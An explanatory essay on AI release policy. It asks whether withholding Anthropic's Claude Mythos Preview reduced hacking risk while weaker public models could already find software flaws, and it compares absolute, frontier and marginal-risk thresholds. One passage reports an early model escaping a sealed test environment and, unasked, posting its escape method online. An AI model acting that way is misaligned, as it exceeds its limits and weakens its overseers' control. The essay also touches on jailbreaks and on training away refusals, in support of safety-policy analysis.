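# Whether Withholding the Most Capable AI Model Matters When Weaker Released Models Cross Danger Thresholds

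## Withheld models, released models and capability thresholds

An artificial intelligence developer may find in testing that a new model can do something dangerous and keep it from the public, while its weaker models stay on sale and other companies' models remain free to download. The American company Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in widely used software and write programs to break in through them. Withholding such a model makes obvious sense if nothing else on the market can do the same, but less so if a weaker model that anyone can rent already can, or could with some help from a competent engineer.

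### Thresholds and safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. One example is the ability to build, unaided, a working exploit, which is a program that uses a flaw in other software to take control of it or crash it. Several developers publish their thresholds in a safety framework, a policy that also states which safeguards must be in place before the company deploys a model that reaches one. These may include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring, checking who the users are, and protecting the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that make up the model) from theft.

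Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, provides an example in its handling of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the test report released with the model in September, uses two levels, CB-1 for making weapons that already exist and CB-2 for making new ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it shared several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for a sibling model, Mythos 5.1, and these limited how far it could replace scarce human experts. The company then released Opus 5.5 with the broader biological safeguards it had built for its strongest public models.

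That placement is a judgement based on a collection of tests, and two careful assessors could disagree about it. For AI research, Anthropic uses a more quantitative test, checking whether AI has produced a lasting doubling in the pace of the company's own development work. For hacking, it has adjusted safeguards according to how capable a model is. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5, so it gave Sonnet 5 safeguards like those on two models in between, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

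Withholding a model becomes relevant when its developer has no safeguards that work. Anthropic said it was in this position with Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the restricted programme, the company wrote that it still had to develop safeguards able to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them first on a less risky Opus model.

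### Degrees of release

A withheld model is a finished model that only its developer, and sometimes selected partners, can use. A released model is available to the public, either through the developer's service or by download. There are several levels of access between full secrecy and free download, and a developer can offer the same model at two levels at once.

At the closed end, only staff use the model. Mythos Preview started close to this point. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Anthropic tested it internally and with a very small outside group before the April announcement. Internal use still carries risks, because withholding a model limits who can instruct it but doesn't control everything it does. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes a test in which researchers asked an early version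 to break out of a sealed environment and send a message to one of them, Sam Bowman. It got out and emailed Bowman, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

A developer can widen access to selected partners and restrict by contract what they do with the model. Anthropic let its Mythos Preview partners use the model only for cybersecurity. A looser approach is to let professionals apply for access. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, which give approved security teams models that block fewer of their requests.

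Most people use AI models through a public service that runs on the developer's computers. Since every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can filter it, record it, or switch off the whole service. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successors to Mythos Preview, for all customers on 12 June 2026 after a US export control directive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Public services differ widely in what they block. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model in early April, had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests. Anthropic noted this two months later when it launched Fable 5, which had several layers of such safeguards.

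Open-weight models are the most open kind of release, because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. One strong example is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which ranked fourth on a general ranking of AI models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in July 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The developer cannot take such a model back once it is released, and users can run it on their own machines without the developer's filters and train away its refusals.

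A more capable model is therefore not always more dangerous to release. A very capable model whose filters work may give the public less hacking ability than a mid-level model with no filters, and a mid-level model that anyone can download may give the public more than either.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

The usual precedent for withholding a model is GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI declined to publish in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI released progressively larger versions and published the full model that November, after the feared harms had not appeared. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes their absence partly to alternatives that were already available. The engineer Chip Huyen objected at the time that the staged release achieved little because the work was "very easily replicable".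 This objection returned in stronger form seven years later.

Developers had mostly added safeguards to their models and released them, but on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it had no plan to make the model generally available. By then the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

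Anthropic offered the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The programme had eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release similarly powerful models in 6 to 18 months. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet*, published a few weeks before the next Mythos release, reported that Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Repair has been slower than discovery,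 and Understanding AI reported that 99% of the bugs the model had found by April still had no patch.

Anthropic probably had reasons besides danger for withholding the model. Understanding AI pointed out that the company was short of computing power and that Mythos Preview was expensive to run, at five times the price of Opus 4.6. It also suggested that Anthropic might want to keep rivals from learning from its best model. These are an outside writer's inferences, but a company with commercial reasons to withhold a model might do so even if the safety gain were small, so the decision alone is weak evidence that the gain was large.

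Opus 4.6, meanwhile, stayed on sale. Axios reported that it had already found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. The gap was much wider when the models had to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. However, Anthropic tested only one of Firefox's layers of defence, and the exploits would not have let a website take over a visitor's computer.

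On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released a model with the same class of ability to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted the contrast with April, when the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic released two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When they flag a request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no hand-over to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed in effect as well as Mythos 5.

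Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, but in those nine weeks the company had become more confident in its filters. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the filters on every kind of request), although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. From then on, Anthropic withheld the unfiltered version of a model that the public already had.

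The hand-over also makes the safety of the stronger model depend on the weaker one. If Opus 4.8, with its lighter safeguards, could give attackers what they needed, blocking Fable 5 and passing the request down would accomplish little. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version, still lists Opus 4.8 as the model that receives most flagged hacking requests.

Further releases followed quickly, and the order of strength between restricted and public models did not hold steady.

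| Date (2026) | Model | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners and other selected organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with strong filters |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners at first |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | The public |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | The public, with the safeguards developed for the most capable models |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | The public, with strong filters |
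| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Approved cybersecurity and biomedical organisations |

Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on hacking tasks. The model still improved at them as its general ability rose, and it came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quoted on the day of release. The next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, was again well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests Anthropic reported. Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the Opus 5.5 system card. With its safeguards off, it scored 67.6% on one of these tests, CyScenarioBench, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. In November, Mythos 5.2 restored the restricted models' lead with a score of 76.3%.

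Although Opus 5.5 belonged to a lower tier, Anthropic stated in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it carried the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models. Six days later, Anthropic applied similar safeguards to the cheaper Sonnet line, Constantin reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (2026). By December 2026 the public could use Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, all with filters. Mythos 5.2 remained available only on application, under the terms in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Security teams could also apply for less filtered access to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

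### The question in two parts

Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. Opus 4.6 had already crossed a threshold for finding unknown flaws in important software before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It built working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, which meets a threshold of ever building one but falls far short of building them reliably and unaided. Users can also make up for some of what a model lacks. They can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a chosen kind of task, or add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, splits up its work, runs it repeatedly and checks its output. The definition must therefore state whether the threshold applies to the model alone or to the model with such help. It must also state whether the threshold stays fixed or moves as other models improve.

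Once a released model has crossed the threshold, by whichever definition, withholding a stronger one may still reduce harm. The stronger model might let less skilled people do the same harm, do it faster and at lower cost, or reach targets that the weaker one cannot. Withholding it might also give defenders some months to repair their software, but it denies the model to the many people who would have used it for ordinary work. If the stronger model would add nothing to what attackers can already do, withholding it has no safety benefit. Otherwise, whether the benefit justifies the loss to ordinary users depends on how much the model would add and how long the delay would last.

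## Absolute thresholds, relative thresholds and marginal risk

A developer deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards can compare its capability with a fixed threshold, with the best model in existence, or with the best model that attackers can already use. The choice matters especially for weaker released models, because the same model can exceed the threshold on one comparison but not another.

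### Three rules

Let C stand for the dangerous capability of the model under assessment, on a scale where a higher number means more ability to do harm. Each comparison gives a rule for when the model needs extra safeguards:

- Under the absolute rule, it needs them if C ≥ T, where T is a fixed number. Other models play no part.
- Under the frontier rule, it needs them if C ≥ B − d, where B is the capability of the best model anywhere, released or not, and d is a chosen margin.
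- Under the availability rule, it needs them if C > A + d, where A is the capability of the best model that anyone can already misuse.

The frontier and availability rules both set relative thresholds. A model crosses the frontier rule's threshold if it is close to the best model, and the availability rule's if it is well ahead of what attackers already have. The European Union's AI Act uses a comparison like the frontier rule's to identify the models it regulates most heavily.

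Working out A takes some judgement. An open-weight model counts in full, because users can train away its refusals. A model behind a developer's filters counts only for the help that gets past them, and a withheld model doesn't count unless someone steals it.

### A worked example

On an invented scale, T is 60 and d is 10. One developer withholds a model that scores 90 and sells one that scores 65. The best open-weight model scores 50. Assuming the filters on the 65-point model work, the open-weight model sets A.

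The absolute threshold is then 60, the frontier threshold is 80 (90 − 10), and the availability threshold is 60 (50 + 10). The withheld model is above all three. The 65-point model needs safeguards under the absolute and availability rules, but not under the frontier rule, because it is 25 points behind the best model.

Suppose a rival now releases an open-weight model that scores 62. The absolute line stays where it was, and so does the frontier line, since the best model still scores 90. The availability line moves up to 72, because attackers can now use a 62-point model.

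| Model | Score | Absolute rule (60 or more) | Frontier rule (80 or more) | Availability rule before the rival's release (above 60) | Availability rule after it (above 72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld model | 90 | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Released model | 65 | Safeguards | None | Safeguards | None |
| Rival's open-weight model | 62 | Safeguards | None | Safeguards | None |
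| Older open-weight model | 50 | None | None | None | None |

The rival's model triggered the availability rule when it was released because it was 12 points ahead of anything attackers had. Once public, it became the baseline, so it no longer triggers the rule. The verdict on the 65-point model also changes, although its abilities have not. Its developer could now drop the filters and give attackers only three more points than they already have. Attackers would still end up 15 points better off than they were before the rival's release.

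The result depends heavily on the assumption about filters. If attackers can get round the filters on the 65-point model, A is 65 from the start and the availability line is at 75. The rival's 62-point model then adds nothing to what is already available, so the rival needs no safeguards, and its open release is acceptable because another company's filters are weak.

The withheld model needs safeguards in every version of the example. Under the availability rule, it would stop needing them only once attackers could use a model scoring 80 or more.

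### Marginal and absolute risk

The rules are meant to limit harm, and capability is a stand-in for it. Some older industries set limits on harm directly, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which leave out much of what determines the actual risk, such as who the attackers are.

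Write R for the expected harm from some threat, such as cyberattacks, over a year. Absolute risk is the whole of R in a given state of the world. Marginal risk is the difference between two states:

marginal risk = R(world with the model) − R(world without it)

The word "absolute" has two meanings here. Absolute risk is a total, while an absolute threshold is one that ignores other models.

Suppose attackers would do 100 units of damage a year with the tools of early 2023, 130 with the best AI models now available, and 134 once a new model comes out. The absolute risk after the release is 134. The marginal risk is 4 compared with a world that has today's other models, and 34 compared with a world that has no modern AI. A company willing to accept an increase of up to 10 would release the model if it measured from today and hold it back if it measured from 2023.

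*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) argues that thresholds should usually refer to marginal risk for harms that people can already cause without AI. The increase in risk should be stated as a number rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The paper treats dangers that AI itself would create, such as a system escaping human control, separately. These risks did not exist before AI, so marginal and absolute risk are the same when measured against the world before AI.

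Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their total probability. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that a comparison can still be informative when the totals are uncertain. For example, researchers can give one group of people a model and another group only a search engine, then see which gets further with a dangerous task. The difference measures how much the model helps, but estimating expected harm from it still requires assumptions about how many people would try.

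### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

The difference between 4 and 34 comes entirely from the baseline, the state of the world from which the developer measures. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

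Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes several different baselines. Anthropic at that time used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before counting any safeguards. Microsoft compared a model with the tools and information currently available, including open-weight models. Amazon compared it with "other publicly available research or existing tools", but it is unclear whether a rival's chatbot counts as a tool.

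Alaga and Chen worry about a drift towards post-AI baselines. The risk added by each new model may then seem acceptable while the combined risk from all of them becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

The recommendation about combined risk is the most demanding because following it takes more than a decision about one model. In the numerical example, a company that withholds its new model keeps the total at 130 instead of letting it rise to 134. If any total above 120 is intolerable, withholding the model isn't enough. Someone would have to lower the total by other means, such as repairing vulnerable software or agreeing on limits across the industry.

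One problem with a pre-AI baseline is that real attackers already have AI. A test that compares a new model with a search engine can credit the new model with a great deal of help that people could have got from last year's model. The baseline is still useful for measuring how much risk has changed since before AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline to model cyberattacks, including phishing by low-skilled criminals and ransomware against small businesses. For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the risk assuming no significant use of AI, then defined marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker makes full use of it. This measures the effect of AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how much risk a developer's next release would add.

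Koessler and colleagues also ask whether the baseline should include models that competitors are expected to release soon. On the capability scale, a company about to release a 90-point model could argue that it is adding only five points because a rival will release an 85-point model within months. If the rival reasons the same way, each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the other to.

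### How small steps add up

The availability rule illustrates the worry about combined risk. Suppose again that the best model attackers can use scores 50. A developer releases an open-weight model that scores 59. It adds nine points, which is under the margin of 10, so it needs no extra safeguards, and it becomes the new baseline. Four more releases follow, at 68, 77, 86 and 95, each adding nine points. Attackers now have a 95-point model, though no release triggered the rule. Releasing the 90-point model at the outset would have triggered it, because that model would have added 40 points at once.

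This is a ratchet, because each release raises the baseline for the next one and nothing lowers it again. Five developers releasing one model each would raise it as much as one developer releasing five, and quite possibly faster. A developer whose new model would add 18 points could also stay under the marginal-risk threshold by releasing a halfway version first.

Under the absolute rule, with T at 60, the 68-point model and every later one need safeguards. Under the frontier rule, the line stays at 80 while the 90-point model remains the best in existence, so the models at 59, 68 and 77 all pass, even though two of them exceed 60.

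The same thing happens with risk in place of capability. If R₀ is the risk before the first release and R₅ the risk after the fifth, then

R₅ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) + (R₄ − R₃) + (R₅ − R₄)

A post-AI baseline limits each bracket on the right but not their sum, which can grow as long as releases continue. A pre-AI baseline limits the left-hand side directly. Requiring that risk never rise more than 20 units above its 2023 level sets a fixed ceiling, so a marginal rule with a fixed baseline works much like an absolute one.

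If each release is allowed to add a fixed percentage to the existing risk, the permitted risk compounds. At 10% per release, it more than doubles after eight releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline. It especially criticizes judging an open-weight release against the previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would be subject to any stricter rule, acknowledges the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

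How well the ratchet describes real risk depends on how harm rises with capability. If harm rises smoothly, each small step in capability adds a little risk, and a developer measuring marginal risk accurately would allow every step. If harm jumps sharply around 60, perhaps because models at that level begin to build working exploits without expert help, the step from 59 to 68 adds a lot of risk. An accurate measurement of marginal risk would show this increase, but the availability rule as written would not detect it, because it is based only on the capability gap, which is still the usual nine points.

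### The case for marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for assessing marginal risk. It is about open-weight models, but the reasoning applies to any release. A model that can help people do harm may add little risk, because they may be able to do the same thing without it. One study the paper discusses found that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The same information was available on the internet, and two studies from early 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve access to it.

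Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing a misuse risk. An assessor names the threat and the people who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that this didn't make the studies wrong, but it did mean they were insufficient to show an increase in risk.

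Applying the steps to two threats gave opposite answers, a difference that a general verdict on whether open models are dangerous would have hidden. The marginal risk of open models was judged low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. The marginal risk was judged considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. Open models could be trained to depict a particular person, ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and had already been used to harm people in this way.

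Their finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and rested on three stated assumptions: that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, that defenders would invest in using those tools to update their security practices, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Mythos Preview cast doubt on the assumption about balance. Project Glasswing can be read as an attempt to keep the assumption about access true by giving defenders the stronger tool first.

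The rationale for the method is that safeguards and withholding also deprive legitimate users of benefits. Kapoor and colleagues list the benefits of open models in particular, including scientific research, competition and outside scrutiny. A restriction that takes these away without hindering attackers does more harm than good. European transport regulators already apply a kind of marginal standard, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But that standard allows no increase in risk, whereas the availability rule allows an increase of up to d each time.

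Three replies to the ratchet objection can be drawn from this work, although it was not written with that objection in mind. The simplest is that marginal analysis doesn't require a moving baseline. The work allows comparison with the present or with other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so an assessor can measure from 2023 as well as from last month. A developer could also use two limits at once, for example no more than 10 points per release and no more than 20 above the starting level of 50. The release at 68 would then pass and the one at 77 would not. This answers the objection, but the 77-point model now needs safeguards even though it adds only nine points to what attackers have, and marginal analysis was supposed to avoid that kind of restriction.

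Another reply is that risk may not accumulate even when capability does, because defenders also adapt, for example by improving spam filters and repairing software. If defenders gain as much from each release as attackers do, five steps of nine points might leave total harm unchanged. The early evidence from 2026 is discouraging, since repairs lagged far behind Mythos Preview's discoveries. Defenders who need a year to repair what a model finds in a week will fall behind if releases come every few months.

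The last reply is that nobody should use marginal risk alone to decide on a release, as Kapoor and colleagues say themselves. Their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks, can't account for unknown dangers, and can identify where different actors need to coordinate but can't make them do it. The ratchet is largely a coordination problem, since each developer's measurement may be correct while nobody is responsible for the total risk. Ziosi and colleagues still listed it as an open problem in April 2026, asking how to make risk measurements comparable between companies and sensitive to accumulation across the industry.

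The objection therefore holds against using marginal risk to permit any release that adds little to what already exists. Marginal risk is still the right measure of what a particular release or restriction would change.

### What each rule does well

The absolute rule is tied most directly to harm. A model that can build exploits that shut down a hospital can do so whether or not a rival has a similar model. The rule is also predictable, because competitors can't change the threshold T, so a developer can plan today for a model it will finish next year.

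An absolute threshold can become outdated as circumstances change. If software makers repair most of the flaws that a 60-point model can find, such a model does less damage than it would have when the threshold was set at 60. The threshold could also become too lenient, for instance if more hospitals connect old equipment to the internet. The Frontier Model Forum also objects on commercial grounds that developers may be unable to sustain a fixed standard if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

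Careful wording can reduce the problem of changing defences. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, collected the hacking thresholds that companies had published. One of OpenAI's referred to automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". One of Meta's referred to finding and exploiting critical flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders could find and patch them. Neither mentions other AI models, so both are absolute in that respect. But unlike a threshold set as a score on a fixed test, they become harder to reach as defences improve.

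Poor measurement is harder to fix. Jackson and colleagues criticise current thresholds because many rely solely on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are only weakly linked to evidence about real attacks. If nobody knows how much harm a 60-point model would do, there is little basis for setting the threshold at 60. C is also uncertain, because a model that scores 55 in the developer's tests may score 65 once users have built tools around it.

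One can apply the frontier rule without knowing where danger begins, which helps when the field is moving quickly and the newest models may have abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Expert testers are scarce, and it is sensible to assign them to the most capable models. The rule also leaves most developers alone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, limits its rules to open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in risky domains, partly to avoid burdening the rest of the open-weight community.

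The frontier rule is a poor test of danger, though. It would flag the most capable model even if every model were harmless, and it would miss dangerous models that were less capable. It would also stop covering a released model once someone built a better one, even in secret. In April 2026, a strict frontier rule would have covered Mythos Preview but not Opus 4.6, which was on public sale with nothing to block hacking requests.

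The availability rule comes closest to addressing a developer's practical question of what releasing the model would change. It can be stricter than the absolute rule. If attackers had nothing better than a 30-point model, a new model scoring 50 would add 20 points and need safeguards, even though 50 is well below T. Such a jump deserves attention because defenders have had no chance to prepare for it.

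The availability rule has another problem besides the ratchet. It requires a developer to know what other companies' models can do and how well their filters work, which is hard to find out. Williams and colleagues note that developers find it difficult to assess even their own models, and that companies may keep details of their safeguards confidential. Overestimating a rival's model makes a company's own model seem to add less risk, so a company that wants to release has a reason to overestimate.

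Both relative rules also need a sensible value for d, and whether two models count as near equals can depend on the test. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 16.5 percentage points at reproducing known software flaws, so the two would count as near equals with a margin of 20 points. But on the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced about 90 times as many working exploits.

### Absolute thresholds and marginal safeguards

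A developer can use an absolute threshold to judge whether a model can do serious harm, because that is a fact about the model. Deciding whether a given safeguard is worthwhile requires a marginal comparison with what would happen without it. The Frontier Model Forum describes company policies as working in two stages along these lines. A company assesses a model more closely once it crosses a capability threshold, then judges separately whether it is safe enough to deploy with particular safeguards in place.

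The value of a safeguard is itself a difference between two worlds:

value of safeguard = R(release without it) − R(release with it)

The earlier example shows how this can change while the threshold stays the same. Before the rival's release, working filters on the 65-point model keep attackers at 50, a reduction of 15 points. Afterwards they keep attackers at 62, a reduction of three points, or a fifth of the earlier effect, even though the model is above T throughout. Withholding the 90-point model keeps attackers 40 points lower before the rival's release and 28 points lower afterwards. The release of a rival model above the threshold therefore reduces the benefit of withholding the stronger one by only 30%, at least if each point on the scale matters equally.

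A fixed threshold is still useful when the marginal calculation determines the safeguards, because a developer can't calculate what a model adds without testing it thoroughly, and the threshold makes that testing mandatory. It also provides a record that doesn't depend on the baseline. A baseline can fall as well as rise, at least when it depends on a model that its developer can switch off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A company that had relaxed its own filters because a similar service was available elsewhere would need to notice when that service disappeared. And if several models in public use are above T, their number is a warning, even when none of them adds much to the others.

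Anthropic's policy in mid-2025 combined the two approaches. It compared the danger of a model without safeguards to the fixed 2023 baseline and set default safeguards for each threshold, but the company could reconsider those safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. Such clauses can bring back the ratchet, since developers may weaken their safeguards step by step even while the threshold stays fixed.

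Tse and colleagues use all three kinds of comparison. Closeness to the frontier determines which open-weight models their framework covers. They apply fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warning to these models, and weigh the benefits of openness against its marginal risks at each stage. They also argue that open-weight models should trigger action at a lower capability level, because a developer can't add filters or withdraw access after release. On the invented scale, that might mean a threshold of 55 for open weights and 60 for models behind a service. The first model in the ratchet, at 59, would then have exceeded the fixed threshold for open weights.

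## How scaffolding, fine-tuning and extra computation raise what a released model can do

Tests before release measure a model together with the software around it and the amount of computation testers allow it. Changing the software or the amount of computation can change the score a great deal, even when the model's parameters stay the same. A capability threshold is meant to cover what people could do with the model after release, so the relevant score, which nobody knows on release day, is that of the best system anyone will build on it.

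Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, found that letting agents send more messages raised some models' scores on a published test of security analysis. They ran 26 models, 19 open-weight and seven closed (usable only through a developer's service). The test capped the number of messages an agent could send, and an agent that hit the cap scored zero for the whole task, including the steps it had already got right. Under the cap, the leading open-weight and closed models were indistinguishable. When they relaxed the cap, the models that had been running out of messages scored higher, and open-weight models got the highest scores. One open-weight model could match the strongest closed ones at less than a tenth of their cost.

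### Ways of raising a finished model

Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do. Scaffolding is the easiest kind to start with, because it changes only the software around the model. It takes engineering time and usually some extra computation. Anyone with an account can build a scaffold for a hosted model, since the scaffold runs on the user's own computer and sends the developer ordinary requests. The developer's filters still check those requests, though possibly one at a time, whereas models with open weights have no such filters.

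A scaffold often helps by supplying something the model lacks. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tested eight models on 25 questions from recent biomedical studies. Working from memory, the open-weight models passed 26% of the tasks on average. With the data and analysis tools, they passed 70%, though some of those answers may not have come from independent analysis. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), tool access also improved the factual accuracy of all four open-weight models tested.

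Written instructions from an expert can also greatly improve a model's performance. *NIBench* (2026) compared 19 models on 56 brain-imaging tasks, with and without a protocol telling them how to do the analysis. Without the protocol, the average score fell by 0.38 for open-weight models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by only 0.09 for closed models. A user who knows the field can therefore get much more out of a weak model than its unaided score suggests. A novice can't write the protocol, and some danger thresholds are based on how much a model helps novices.

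Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that it typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They estimated that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would cost $500,000 and 0.01% would cost $5,000. Users can fine-tune a hosted model only if its developer sells that service, and the developer can then inspect the training data. Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model. The hardware and expertise needed for the largest open-weight models are an obstacle, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But only one of them has to fine-tune the model, because the modified version can be shared as easily as the original.

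The remaining method is to spend more computation on each task, by letting the model reason for longer, take more steps or try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time, so extra attempts usually help less than this. Repetition also helps only if the user can tell which attempt worked. A program can check whether an exploit crashes its target, but checking a plan for a biological experiment may take weeks in a laboratory. Each attempt on a hosted model costs money and leaves a record with the developer, while the number of attempts on an open-weight model is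 limited by the user's hardware.

These methods are hard to separate, because a scaffold that makes a model review its work also makes it do more work. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested scaffolds for OpenAI's Codex agent on puzzle environments. In one set of puzzles, ranking the scaffolds by score gave the same order as ranking them by computation used. Extra computation is a plausible cause of the gains, but the causation could also run the other way, because an agent that gets further in a puzzle has more to work on.

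### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point improvement on a maths test and a ten-point improvement on a biology test are not the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have produced it. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computation K, and a later enhancement raises its score to p*. Let K′ be the computation needed to train a model that scores p* without the enhancement. Then

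compute-equivalent gain = K′ / K

Davidson and colleagues' clearest example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, maths and dates. They estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computation to train. Because Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than just matching it, by that estimate it would have taken more than 20 times the training computation to get the same improvement without the tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computation used to train the original model.

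Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and many matched more than 20 times, but some were expensive to run. Having a separate checker pick the best of 100 candidate solutions matched more than 26 times the training compute on a maths test, but multiplied the cost of each answer by about 200. The gains were also often narrow. A calculator improves a model's arithmetic, for example, while 20 times the training compute would have improved nearly everything it does. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers, had limited confidence in any single figure, and couldn't say how large the gains would be if the techniques were combined.

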